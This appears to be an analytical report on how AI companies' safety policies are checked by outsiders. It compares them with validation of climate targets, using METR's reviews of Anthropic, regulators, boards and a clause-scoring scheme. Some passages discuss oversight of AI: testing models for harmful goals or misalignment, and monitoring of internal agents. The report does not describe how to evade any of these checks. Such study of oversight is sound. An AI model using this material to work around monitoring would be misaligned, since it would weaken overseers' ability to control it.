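Larger companies are those with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 staff, plus many medium-sized ones in rich countries. They need at least "limited assurance", in which an outside firm states that it found no sign of material error, a weaker statement than auditors make about a company's accounts. Smaller companies are encouraged but not required to get limited assurance.

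The consequences of missing a target are mild. Under SBTi's *Reporting & Assessing Target Progress* (2026), companies pursue targets on a "best-efforts basis". A company that falls short can set a new target if it shows that it used the means within its control and took credible action against the obstacles. SBTi plans to set minimum levels of progress for companies that want to renew in a later manual. The criteria published alongside the standard (SBTi, 2026) also recommend that a company that misses its target buy carbon removals, but these don't count towards the target.

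A best-efforts rule is reasonable for a steelmaker waiting for its national grid to become cleaner, but it means the exact number in the target overstates the obligation. A promise to cut emissions by 42 per cent becomes a promise to try, which Abbott and colleagues would rate the same as the International Monetary Fund's duty to "endeavor". Much will depend on how strictly validators judge whether a company tried.

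### Lapsed commitments

SBTi has been firmer with companies that promise a target and never submit one. It used to delete them from its list. In November 2022 it announced that they would stay on the dashboard with the label "commitment removed". S&P Global reported the change alongside complaints that the initiative didn't hold companies accountable.

The label attracted wide attention in March 2024, when SBTi applied it to long-term goals. Stone reported in *'Commitment removed'*, for BusinessGreen, that more than 200 companies received it, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. Microsoft and Unilever still had validated near-term targets and had missed the deadline only for a long-term one, though some of the coverage implied that the labelled companies had given up on climate action.

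This is a kind of enforcement, because a large company can't negotiate its way out of the label and journalists can find it in a spreadsheet. But it punishes companies for submitting targets late rather than for high emissions. A company can also undo the damage, because SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* says companies can still submit a target and have it approved, whatever the status of their commitment.

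The meat company JBS lost its listing in the same month. Two weeks earlier, New York's attorney general had sued its American arm over its pledge to reach net zero by 2040, as Just Food reported. SBTi could only change an entry on its dashboard, while the attorney general could ask a court to make JBS drop the pledge. In 2025 the company settled for $1.1 million and agreed to call net zero a goal instead of a commitment. The state used its much greater power against misleading advertising and did not make JBS emit less.

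### The dispute over carbon credits

A carbon credit represents a tonne of emissions that someone else has avoided or removed. SBTi had not let companies count credits towards their reduction targets. On 9 April 2024 its board announced that it intended to let companies use certificates, including carbon credits, against emissions from their suppliers and customers. These emissions are often the largest part of a company's footprint and the hardest to cut.

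Many of SBTi's staff signed a letter to management asking the board to withdraw the statement and the chief executive to resign, partly because they thought the board had bypassed its procedure for changing SBTi's standards. Within days the board clarified that no rule had changed yet. The chief executive announced in July that he was leaving for personal reasons. Later that month SBTi published a review of the evidence it had received, which suggested that many types of credit were ineffective.

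In Hart's terms, this was a dispute over a rule of change. Companies had accepted the criteria as an outside standard, but the validator's board could loosen them, and for a few days it appeared to have done so. Staff who disagreed had no vote, but they were able to resist, largely because they could accuse the board of ignoring a written procedure.

Version 2.0 went through that procedure. After two public consultations, the Technical Council approved it on 8 May 2026 and the board adopted it on 21 May. SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* describes credits as "a complement and not a substitute" for cutting emissions. Companies can earn separate recognition for paying towards climate projects elsewhere. Trellis calls this a departure for SBTi.

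The levels of recognition differ greatly in cost. Suppose a large company still emits 50 million tonnes a year, counting its suppliers and customers. The top level requires a budget of $80 for every tonne, or $4 billion a year. The lowest requires the company to cover 1 per cent of its emissions, which costs $10 million at the recommended $20 a tonne. A reader who sees only that SBTi has "recognised" the company can't tell which level it met.

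NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the targets themselves. The new standard gives companies more ways to set a target, and the institute warns that validation may no longer distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. More choice may bring in companies that the old methods didn't suit, but it makes validation a less informative sign of ambition.

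### How independent the validator is

SBTi used to both write the criteria and check targets against them, which gave it a reason to write criteria that would attract fee-paying applicants. In late 2024 it launched a subsidiary, SBTi Services, to do the checking. According to SBTi's *Validation services*, the subsidiary is a separate legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. But the standard-setter owns all of it, so the separation is weaker than that between a legislature and a court.

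In July 2026 the subsidiary also began selling assessments of how ready a company is for Version 2.0. SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service* offers each customer a dedicated analyst, a report and a review call for a fixed fee based on the company's size. This will probably improve applications, but it also means that the same organisation may advise a company on its target and later decide whether the target passes.

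Bradley and Kelley judge a body's independence by five things: how exactly its mandate is defined, who oversees it, how it makes decisions, who controls its money, and how easily a party can leave. SBTi does well on oversight and money when dealing with any single company. No applicant can dismiss its staff, and with over 12,000 companies on its books, it can afford to lose one company's fees. It does badly on ease of exit, because a company can leave whenever it likes. If many companies found the criteria too strict, they could leave together, and SBTi would lose all their fees.

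Version 2.0 refers throughout to validators that SBTi "recognises", which would allow others to compete with SBTi Services. Competition would end the subsidiary's monopoly, but it could also let companies choose the most lenient validator.

### What happened to emissions

In an SBTi survey, 86 per cent of companies reported a positive effect on the pace of their emissions cuts. This is weak evidence because the respondents had chosen to take part and had reason to think well of that choice.

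Independent researchers found a more mixed record among 81 early adopters (Giesekam et al., *Science-Based Targets: On Target?*, 2021). Most of the targets were on track or already met, but just under half of the companies were behind on at least one.

In 2022, Bjørn and colleagues examined whether the reported cuts were real at 115 companies with validated targets, many of which had bought renewable energy certificates. A company that buys these can report lower emissions from its electricity even if the purchase doesn't cause anyone to generate more clean power. When they excluded the certificates, the companies' combined emissions from purchased energy between 2015 and 2019 no longer fell fast enough to match the 1.5°C goal. They estimated that if the trend continued, 42 per cent of the promised cuts in these emissions would not happen in the real world. The accounting rules allowed the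 certificates, so the validators had made no mistake. To address this, Version 2.0 bases emissions targets for purchased energy on the grid that supplies the company, though companies can still use certificates towards a different kind of electricity target.

The best evidence on missed targets covers companies in general, not just those with SBTi's approval. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. About 9 per cent missed their targets and another 31 per cent stopped reporting on them, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from 9 to 40 per cent. The press covered only three of the failures. Version 2.0 should make it harder for companies to drop a target unnoticed, because they must agree to let SBTi display their results within six months of the final assessment. A company could presumably still avoid this disclosure by leaving the scheme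 first.

None of these studies shows that validation itself reduces emissions, because companies choose whether to apply. Suppose that companies with validated targets cut emissions by 4 per cent a year, up from 3.5 per cent before they applied, while other companies cut theirs by 1 per cent throughout. Validation can then explain at most half a point of the 3-point gap. Even that half-point might come from a new chief executive who both applied for validation and closed a coal boiler.

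The economists Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower emissions were more likely to make climate commitments, whereas Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies. SBTi's rules also currently prevent most fossil fuel producers from having a target validated. The companies on the dashboard are therefore a poor guide to how validation would affect the heaviest emitters.

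### Where validation belongs on the two ladders

On Abbott and colleagues' scale for dispute settlement, SBTi comes closest to non-binding arbitration, the fourth of seven levels. A validator applies general criteria and can reject a target, but the company may keep the rejected target and go unlisted. The match is loose because the company is the only party. An investor who thinks a company has missed its target can't ask a validator to rule on it.

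The ladder for making and implementing rules fits better. SBTi belongs around the fifth of eight rungs, with bodies that monitor and publish what they find. The second rung covers legally binding regulations that apply to members who don't opt out. SBTi's criteria aren't legally binding, though one could argue for that rung because every company that wants a new target after January 2028 will have to use Version 2.0.

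A validated target is therefore low on obligation, high on precision and moderate on delegation, in the same row of the original table as Agenda 21. Most of the delegated authority is over what the company should promise. A rater should score that separately from authority to decide whether the company kept its promise, which should score close to zero until the first assessments under Version 2.0.

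### What AI safety thresholds would need

Stelling and colleagues' index gives an AI company credit for defining a danger level even if the level is too high to stop a dangerous model. A validator could refuse to approve such a level. But SBTi can reject a 70,000-tonne target because climate scientists have estimated how fast global emissions must fall, and because companies measure emissions in the same unit under shared accounting rules. AI developers have not agreed on a total acceptable risk to divide among themselves, and two companies' tests for the same danger may not be comparable. Someone would have to settle both issues before a validator could check much more than whether a policy contains the expected sections.

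The validator would also have to check performance before an AI model is released, not at the end of a five-year cycle. A company that misses its climate target by 5 per cent does roughly 5 per cent more harm than it promised and can catch up later, but a developer that releases one model without the promised safeguards may do most of the damage before the review. The validator would need access to the unreleased model and the test results, not just the developer's summary of them. "Best efforts" would be a poor standard for this check, because a safeguard that the developer honestly tried to build may still not work.

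A validator for AI developers would also be harder to fund. If SBTi rejects one company, it risks one fee among thousands. A validator that depended equally on twelve developers would risk a twelfth of its income with each rejection, and a few of those developers would matter far more to its reputation than the rest. It would need money that no developer could withdraw, either from a government or from a compulsory levy on all developers. The levy would require a law, as would any power to stop a developer from leaving after a rejection.

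## Who outside the company interprets or checks an AI safety policy

AI companies don't need outside approval to adopt a safety policy, and nobody validates their danger thresholds the way the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) validates climate targets. But by late 2026 several outside bodies could examine how a company applied its policy, and at least one could give the company orders.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

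Most outside review depends on the company's consent. METR, which introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework, has done much of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out.

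METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

The terms of outside review can differ even at one company. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, which explains the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a METR team would get access similar to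 an employee's and would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

OpenAI has also let outsiders in. METR tested the systems with which it monitors its internal AI agents, and published the results.

Anthropic's policy requires it to obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic must also obtain a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In a public review, the reviewer receives a nearly complete copy of the report and has 30 days to comment. The reviewer can publish its disagreements and any complaints about how Anthropic treated it, but not confidential information. Anthropic doesn't have to accept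 the reviewer's view, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

A reviewer without authority may still get a text changed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. For example, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

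More outside reviewers should arrive soon. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The deadline is precise enough for anyone to notice if a company misses it, but the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so nobody would have a legal claim under it.

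### Government bodies

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before release. Its British counterpart joined some of the tests. The institutes published some results, but the agreements gave them no power to stop a release. They tested what models could do and did not check whether a company had followed its policy.

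The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has much more authority. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses. A company that offers its models in Europe is subject to these powers even if it doesn't sign the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little of what it finds.

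### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is partly independent, because Anthropic designed it so that its members would have no financial stake in the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. GovAI explains that the board and the Trust must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Management can't overrule them in that case. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so the Trust could lose these powers without its consent.

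The foundation that controls OpenAI has a safety and security committee that can halt a release, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025 when the company restructured.

Abbott and colleagues defined delegation as giving authority to third parties, and a company's own directors are not usually considered third parties. A rater should record internal bodies such as board committees separately, or a company with a powerful committee could appear to have accepted outside oversight.

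| Reviewer | What it may see | Does its view bind? | May it publish? | Can the company end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR team at Anthropic | Much internal data; staff interviews | No | Yes, after redactions | Yes |
| Reviewer of an Anthropic risk report | A nearly complete report | No | Yes in a public review, except confidential details | Yes, by amending the policy |
| US and British testing institutes | Models, often before release | No | Some results | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
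| European Commission | Documents and models it demands | Yes, subject to the courts | Within limits on trade secrets | No, while it sells in Europe |
| Anthropic's Trust | Risk reports and briefings | On some decisions | The policy gives it no such right | The board can change its role in the policy |

Abbott and colleagues' scale for making and implementing rules has eight levels. The Commission is at the top level, which covers binding regulation with central enforcement. METR is at the fifth level from the top when it publishes its findings, as is SBTi. If the company can keep a review private, the reviewer is closer to the sixth level, which covers confidential monitoring.

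### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

The most revealing case so far is the threshold that Anthropic's policy sets for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met "if we determine" either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that Anthropic can "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

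Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year. The definition is unusually exact, but the company chooses what counts as the normal rate. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on some test and now gains 20. Its progress has doubled, but if it counts an earlier spell of 12.5 points a year as normal, its progress is only 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic noted in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had also changed this threshold earlier in the year.

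The public version of that report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

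METR could make this comparison because Anthropic had let METR staff work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the public measurements couldn't establish whether the speed-up was above or below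 2.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least knew that the published case was incomplete. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all.

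On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't. A day later, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had now crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

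Anthropic was meanwhile revising the filing for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026) compared three versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones.

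Several outsiders had interpreted the same clause by then, one of them with deep access to the company's data. Their interpretations had no effect under the policy, because the clause depends on what Anthropic determines. METR may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic had to read METR's findings to redact them. But Anthropic gave its warning on 2 November, before METR published anything, and could have reached the same conclusion alone.

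Relying on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because benchmarks measure models that the company has already built and may show faster progress only after the research has sped up. But expectations are harder to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence. Anthropic's decision appeared to go against its own interest, but the public saw little of the evidence for it.

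Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this stage include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, and testing whether its models have harmful goals. It also promises risk reports with at least one outside review. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

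Anthropic's promise to delay development while it has a significant lead depends partly on whether it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this same threshold. The text leaves unclear whether Anthropic met that condition. The day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have crossed the threshold. A critic could argue that a company expecting such rapid progress must be about to have a highly capable model. Anthropic could answer that its finding was about its pace of research, not about any particular model. The Responsible Scaling Officer would settle the question, and Anthropic would also judge whether it had a significant lead.

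### Proposals for stronger checks

Anthropic argues in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. It wants this for the whole industry, but hasn't given any outsider that power over its own releases. For now it promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Reviewers could check whether the August report came out on time and disclosed each redaction, but not whether "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly summarized the evidence.

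Another proposal is for governments to license private verification organisations. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve bodies to certify AI developers. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill didn't pass that year.

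Legislators can also require audits directly, and an Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. A company that expects a bad result can't cancel an audit required by law. But if the law sets no minimum standard for the policy, an auditor may only be able to confirm that the company kept promises that were very easy to keep.

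Cotra thinks much of this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She would prefer evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. This is a strong objection to auditors certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking whether a company ran the tests or kept the logs it promised.

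Companies want to keep the evidence secret, and some of it may be dangerous to publish. The usual proposal is to let a trusted reviewer see everything and publish only its conclusions. The Anthropic case shows that this is possible, but the public still has to rely on the reviewer's judgment. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the company. Elected officials could then see the evidence without making it public, and the company would have less freedom to withhold material than it has with an evaluator it invites.

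Reviewers also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR goes further by refusing payment, but it still needs the companies to give it access. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, a less obvious choice for an independent evaluator because the two formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Anthropic's models. Desai (2026), discussing the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is fair. Cotra answers that if evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can see which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

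Few people can do this work. METR has assessed several of the largest developers, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so companies and regulators may rely on the same experts. A legal duty to hire auditors could persuade more people to train for the job, but it could also create demand for superficial audits before enough of them are ready. The European Code of Practice generally expects signatories to have outside evaluators test their models, but it excuses a company that searched early and found nobody qualified.

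## Scoring AI safety policies on all three dimensions

No published study seems to have scored AI companies' safety policies on obligation, precision and delegation together. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, used the three dimensions to decide what kind of rules a proposed international AI organisation should make. They adopted Abbott and Snidal's definitions of hard and soft law and worked through six trade-offs. Several pointed towards hard law, for instance because breaches would be difficult to detect and one country's AI policy would affect others. But governments knew too little about the technology, and disagreed too much, to accept binding rules soon, so Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted the organisation to start with recommendations, guidelines and standards, and perhaps move to harder rules later.

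They did not assign numerical scores, but they observed that companies and other private bodies can use only soft law directly. If so, a company's own policy will rate low on legal obligation, however firmly it is worded.

### What existing instruments measure

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores aren't due only to an impossible standard.

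Some of the criteria overlap with the three dimensions. Most companies weakened their obligations by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing. Precision was also weak. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because words such as "severe" came with no measurable test. The governance criteria are the closest to delegation, but they also reward internal arrangements. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. This difference doesn't measure delegation, because an executive employed by the company isn't a third party.

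Someone could regroup the relevant criteria under the three dimensions, since the scores and the reasons for them are public. This would take some care, because a company can lose points on a single criterion for leaving a practice out, describing it vaguely or keeping discretion over it.

Other instruments are less direct measures of how strongly a text commits its author. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored what companies had disclosed about their conduct against voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. A company with a weak written policy could score well on that test if its conduct was careful. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but didn't apply it to any company. The rubric grades broad qualities such as robustness, and a company may still be free to drop a robust plan at will.

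*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) contains a rubric for scoring legislative bills from 0 to 100 with a language model. The instructions list phrases that often signal a testing requirement, such as "shall conduct testing". Companies usually write "we will test" instead, so the list would need rewriting for use on company policies.

### Scoring changes instead of policies

Zhu comes closest to covering all three dimensions, but the study measures how policies change and not how strong they are. A change to one of the study's 710 commitments counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, how much the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. For the strength of the obligation, Zhu used a ladder with four rungs:

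1. "must", "will", "commit to", or a plain statement of current practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

If "we evaluate every model" gets the highest rating, the coder doesn't have to guess what the present tense means, but some sentences that only describe what a company does now will be rated too high. Zhu decided against coding only the verbs because most of the material changes involved scope, actors or consequences.

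Real revisions show why scoring all three dimensions was sensible, because a policy can lose precision or delegation without swapping "will" for "may". Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In the next version, the company wrote only "from historical rates", which is less precise, although it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access for testing. Its second version reduced delegation by keeping only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned the difference.

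In Zhu's data, 75 per cent of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If the additions are included, the share falls to just under half of all material changes, so "policies are getting weaker" is a stronger claim than the data support.

Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. Of the 392 changes in revisions that came with an account, 64 per cent failed a strict test, which required the account to make clear that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Under a lenient test, which required the account only to point to the right group of commitments, 30 per cent failed. Weakenings failed the strict test more often than strengthenings (70 per cent against 52), but the gap nearly vanished under the lenient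 test. Companies apparently do mention the areas where they have weakened a commitment, but often without saying that they weakened it.

The main doubt about these figures is still their reliance on language models, which also did every independent check of the coding. Two models that had not done the first pass agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, scoring above 0.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Alpha was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced a change. The lenient figure also fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict figure moved only from 67 to 64. The direction of the changes is therefore much better established than whether the company announced them.

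All of these models are Claude models, made by Anthropic, and two of the twelve revisions were Anthropic's own. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since 88 per cent of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments were scored as weakenings, compared with 67 per cent for the other six companies. But models from one family may misread a text in the same way, so a human coder working independently would be a better check.

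The released data record which of the six features each change affected, so a researcher could sort the changes by obligation, precision and delegation without recoding them.

### Three clauses from one policy

Scoring levels takes more judgment than scoring changes. Three clauses show where that judgment is needed. All three are from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, so the scores can't rank one company against another. OpenAI's framework would have been a risky choice, since Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

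- On evaluation, Anthropic will publish a risk report "every 3-6 months". For each model in scope, the report will document capability and alignment evaluations and their results.
- On pausing, Anthropic will delay development and deployment "as needed" while it believes it has a significant lead in highly capable models.
- On outside review, Anthropic will obtain one if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

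All three clauses belong on the same rung of the original six-rung ladder of obligation. The nearest is the fifth, for norms and guidelines from bodies without the power to make law, because Anthropic is a company and calls the policy "our voluntary framework". "Voluntary" falls just short of the express denial of intent to be bound that defines the sixth rung, though one could argue for placing them there. If a court held that California's SB 53 covers this document, all three would move up together. They also share a rung on Zhu's ladder, because each relies on "will".

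The clauses differ more on precision, which has five levels. Anyone can check whether six months have passed since the last risk report. It is less clear which evaluations a report must contain, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which ones will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The questions this leaves open are substantial but limited, so the evaluation clause goes on the second level.

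The pausing clause depends on a "strong argument" that Anthropic has contained the risk, a delay "as needed" and a "significant lead". These phrases mean little until someone applies them to a particular situation, so the clause sits on the fourth level of precision, with other standards.

The outside review clause is harder to place, but the third level, for rules that leave broad discretion, seems about right. The clause gives exact numbers and defines "significantly redacted", but unless the Trust asks for a review, it applies only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic clarified that threshold in April after readers pointed out that the wording could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. It revised the definition again in July and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

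Only the review clause delegates anything. External reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't overrule Anthropic, which matches the fifth of the eight levels for making and implementing rules. The evaluation clause allows outside parties to run evaluations "as appropriate" but doesn't require Anthropic to use them, and the pausing clause involves no outsiders.

Since the ladders have different numbers of rungs, the scores need a common scale before anyone can add them. For a clause on rung r of a ladder with n rungs, counting from the top:

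score = (n − r) / (n − 1)

The top rung scores 1, the bottom rung scores 0, and the rungs between them are evenly spaced. The fifth rung from the top therefore scores 1/5, or 0.20, for obligation, which has six rungs, and 3/7, or 0.43, for delegation, which has eight.

| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pausing | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
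| Outside review | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

### Counting the imprecise words

The dictionary measure provides a way to check the precision scores without judging meaning. Its simplest version uses only the seven starting words, which include "appropriate" and "reasonable".

| Clause | Sentences | With a listed word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Pausing | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside review | 6 | 1 | 17% |

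Reading the clauses gives the opposite order. The pausing clause gets a perfect score because "strong", "needed" and "significant" aren't among the seven words. Using the measure's full list of 54 words could only raise these shares. If the list contains "significant" or "needed", the pausing clause rises to 33 per cent. If the software also matches "significantly", the review clause rises to 50 per cent.

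The words that the short list does catch weaken the commitments only slightly. In the evaluation clause, "as appropriate" affects who runs the tests and what other evidence the report includes, but not whether Anthropic must report its evaluations. In the review clause, "reasonable" describes an imagined outside safety researcher. Redactions are significant if they hide information that such a person would consider important in judging the risk. This test is stricter than asking whether Anthropic considers the information important, although people inside the company or its Trust still apply the test.

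The shares are also unstable in short passages. After promising regular risk reports, Anthropic explains in the next sentence that it won't publish one with every new model. Including that sentence would lower the evaluation clause's share from 50 to 33 per cent without making any promise more exact. Three clauses are far too few to fairly test a measure built for whole treaties, but these results are a good reason not to use it on single clauses.

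### Adding the scores under two sets of weights

Suppose one rater follows the priorities of Abbott and colleagues and weights obligation at 4, delegation at 3 and precision at 2. Another thinks precision matters most when no court can fill in the details, and weights precision at 4, obligation at 3 and delegation at 2. The maximum total is 9 with either set of weights. The first rater's total for the review clause is (4 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.50) + (3 × 0.43), or about 3.1.

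| Clause | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Evaluation | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Pausing | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The first rater puts outside review well ahead of evaluation, and the second puts evaluation slightly ahead. Obligation can't affect the order because all three clauses have the same obligation score. Evaluation leads outside review by 0.25 on precision and trails it by 0.43 on delegation, so it comes first only if precision counts for more than 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7 times as much as delegation. The policy gives no basis for choosing a weight above or below that ratio.

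### Rungs for a text its author can amend alone

The original ladder of obligation was for agreements between states, where legal status varies a great deal and no party can rewrite the text alone. In a company policy, legal status is usually the same throughout, so scoring it clause by clause would do little to help a rater compare the clauses. The rater can instead record legal status once for the whole document and use the ladder to measure how the company could get out of each promise.

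Delegation needs new rungs for a similar reason. The treaty ladders describe what an outsider may do, and they largely take it for granted that one party can't abolish the outsider's role. A company often can. One possible replacement for both ladders is:

| Score | Obligation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A firm duty that the company can't change without an outsider's consent | An outsider's decision binds, and the company can't end the arrangement alone |
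| 0.75 | A firm duty that depends on dates or facts outsiders can check | An outsider's decision binds until the company ends the arrangement |
| 0.50 | A firm duty that depends on the company's own judgment | An outsider sees the evidence and can publish disagreements |
| 0.25 | A duty to try or to consider | An outsider advises in private, or the company controls publication |
| 0 | A permission or a statement of hopes | No outsider has a role |

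No clause in Anthropic's policy reaches the top rung for obligation. The board can approve a change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect, so readers might not learn that a promise has been dropped until it no longer applies. A company that promised 90 days' notice before weakening a clause would deserve a separate rung just below the top, because it could still back out, but not as soon as the promise became inconvenient.

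The evaluation clause scores 0.75 for obligation, mainly because it sets a deadline. The pause clause scores 0.50 because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead. The review clause also scores 0.50, because people within the company or its Trust decide whether the conditions for a review apply. A rater who considered the Trust independent enough might score it higher. For delegation, the review clause scores 0.50 and the other two stay at zero. The precision scale needs no new levels, because a deadline is just as exact no matter who can change it.

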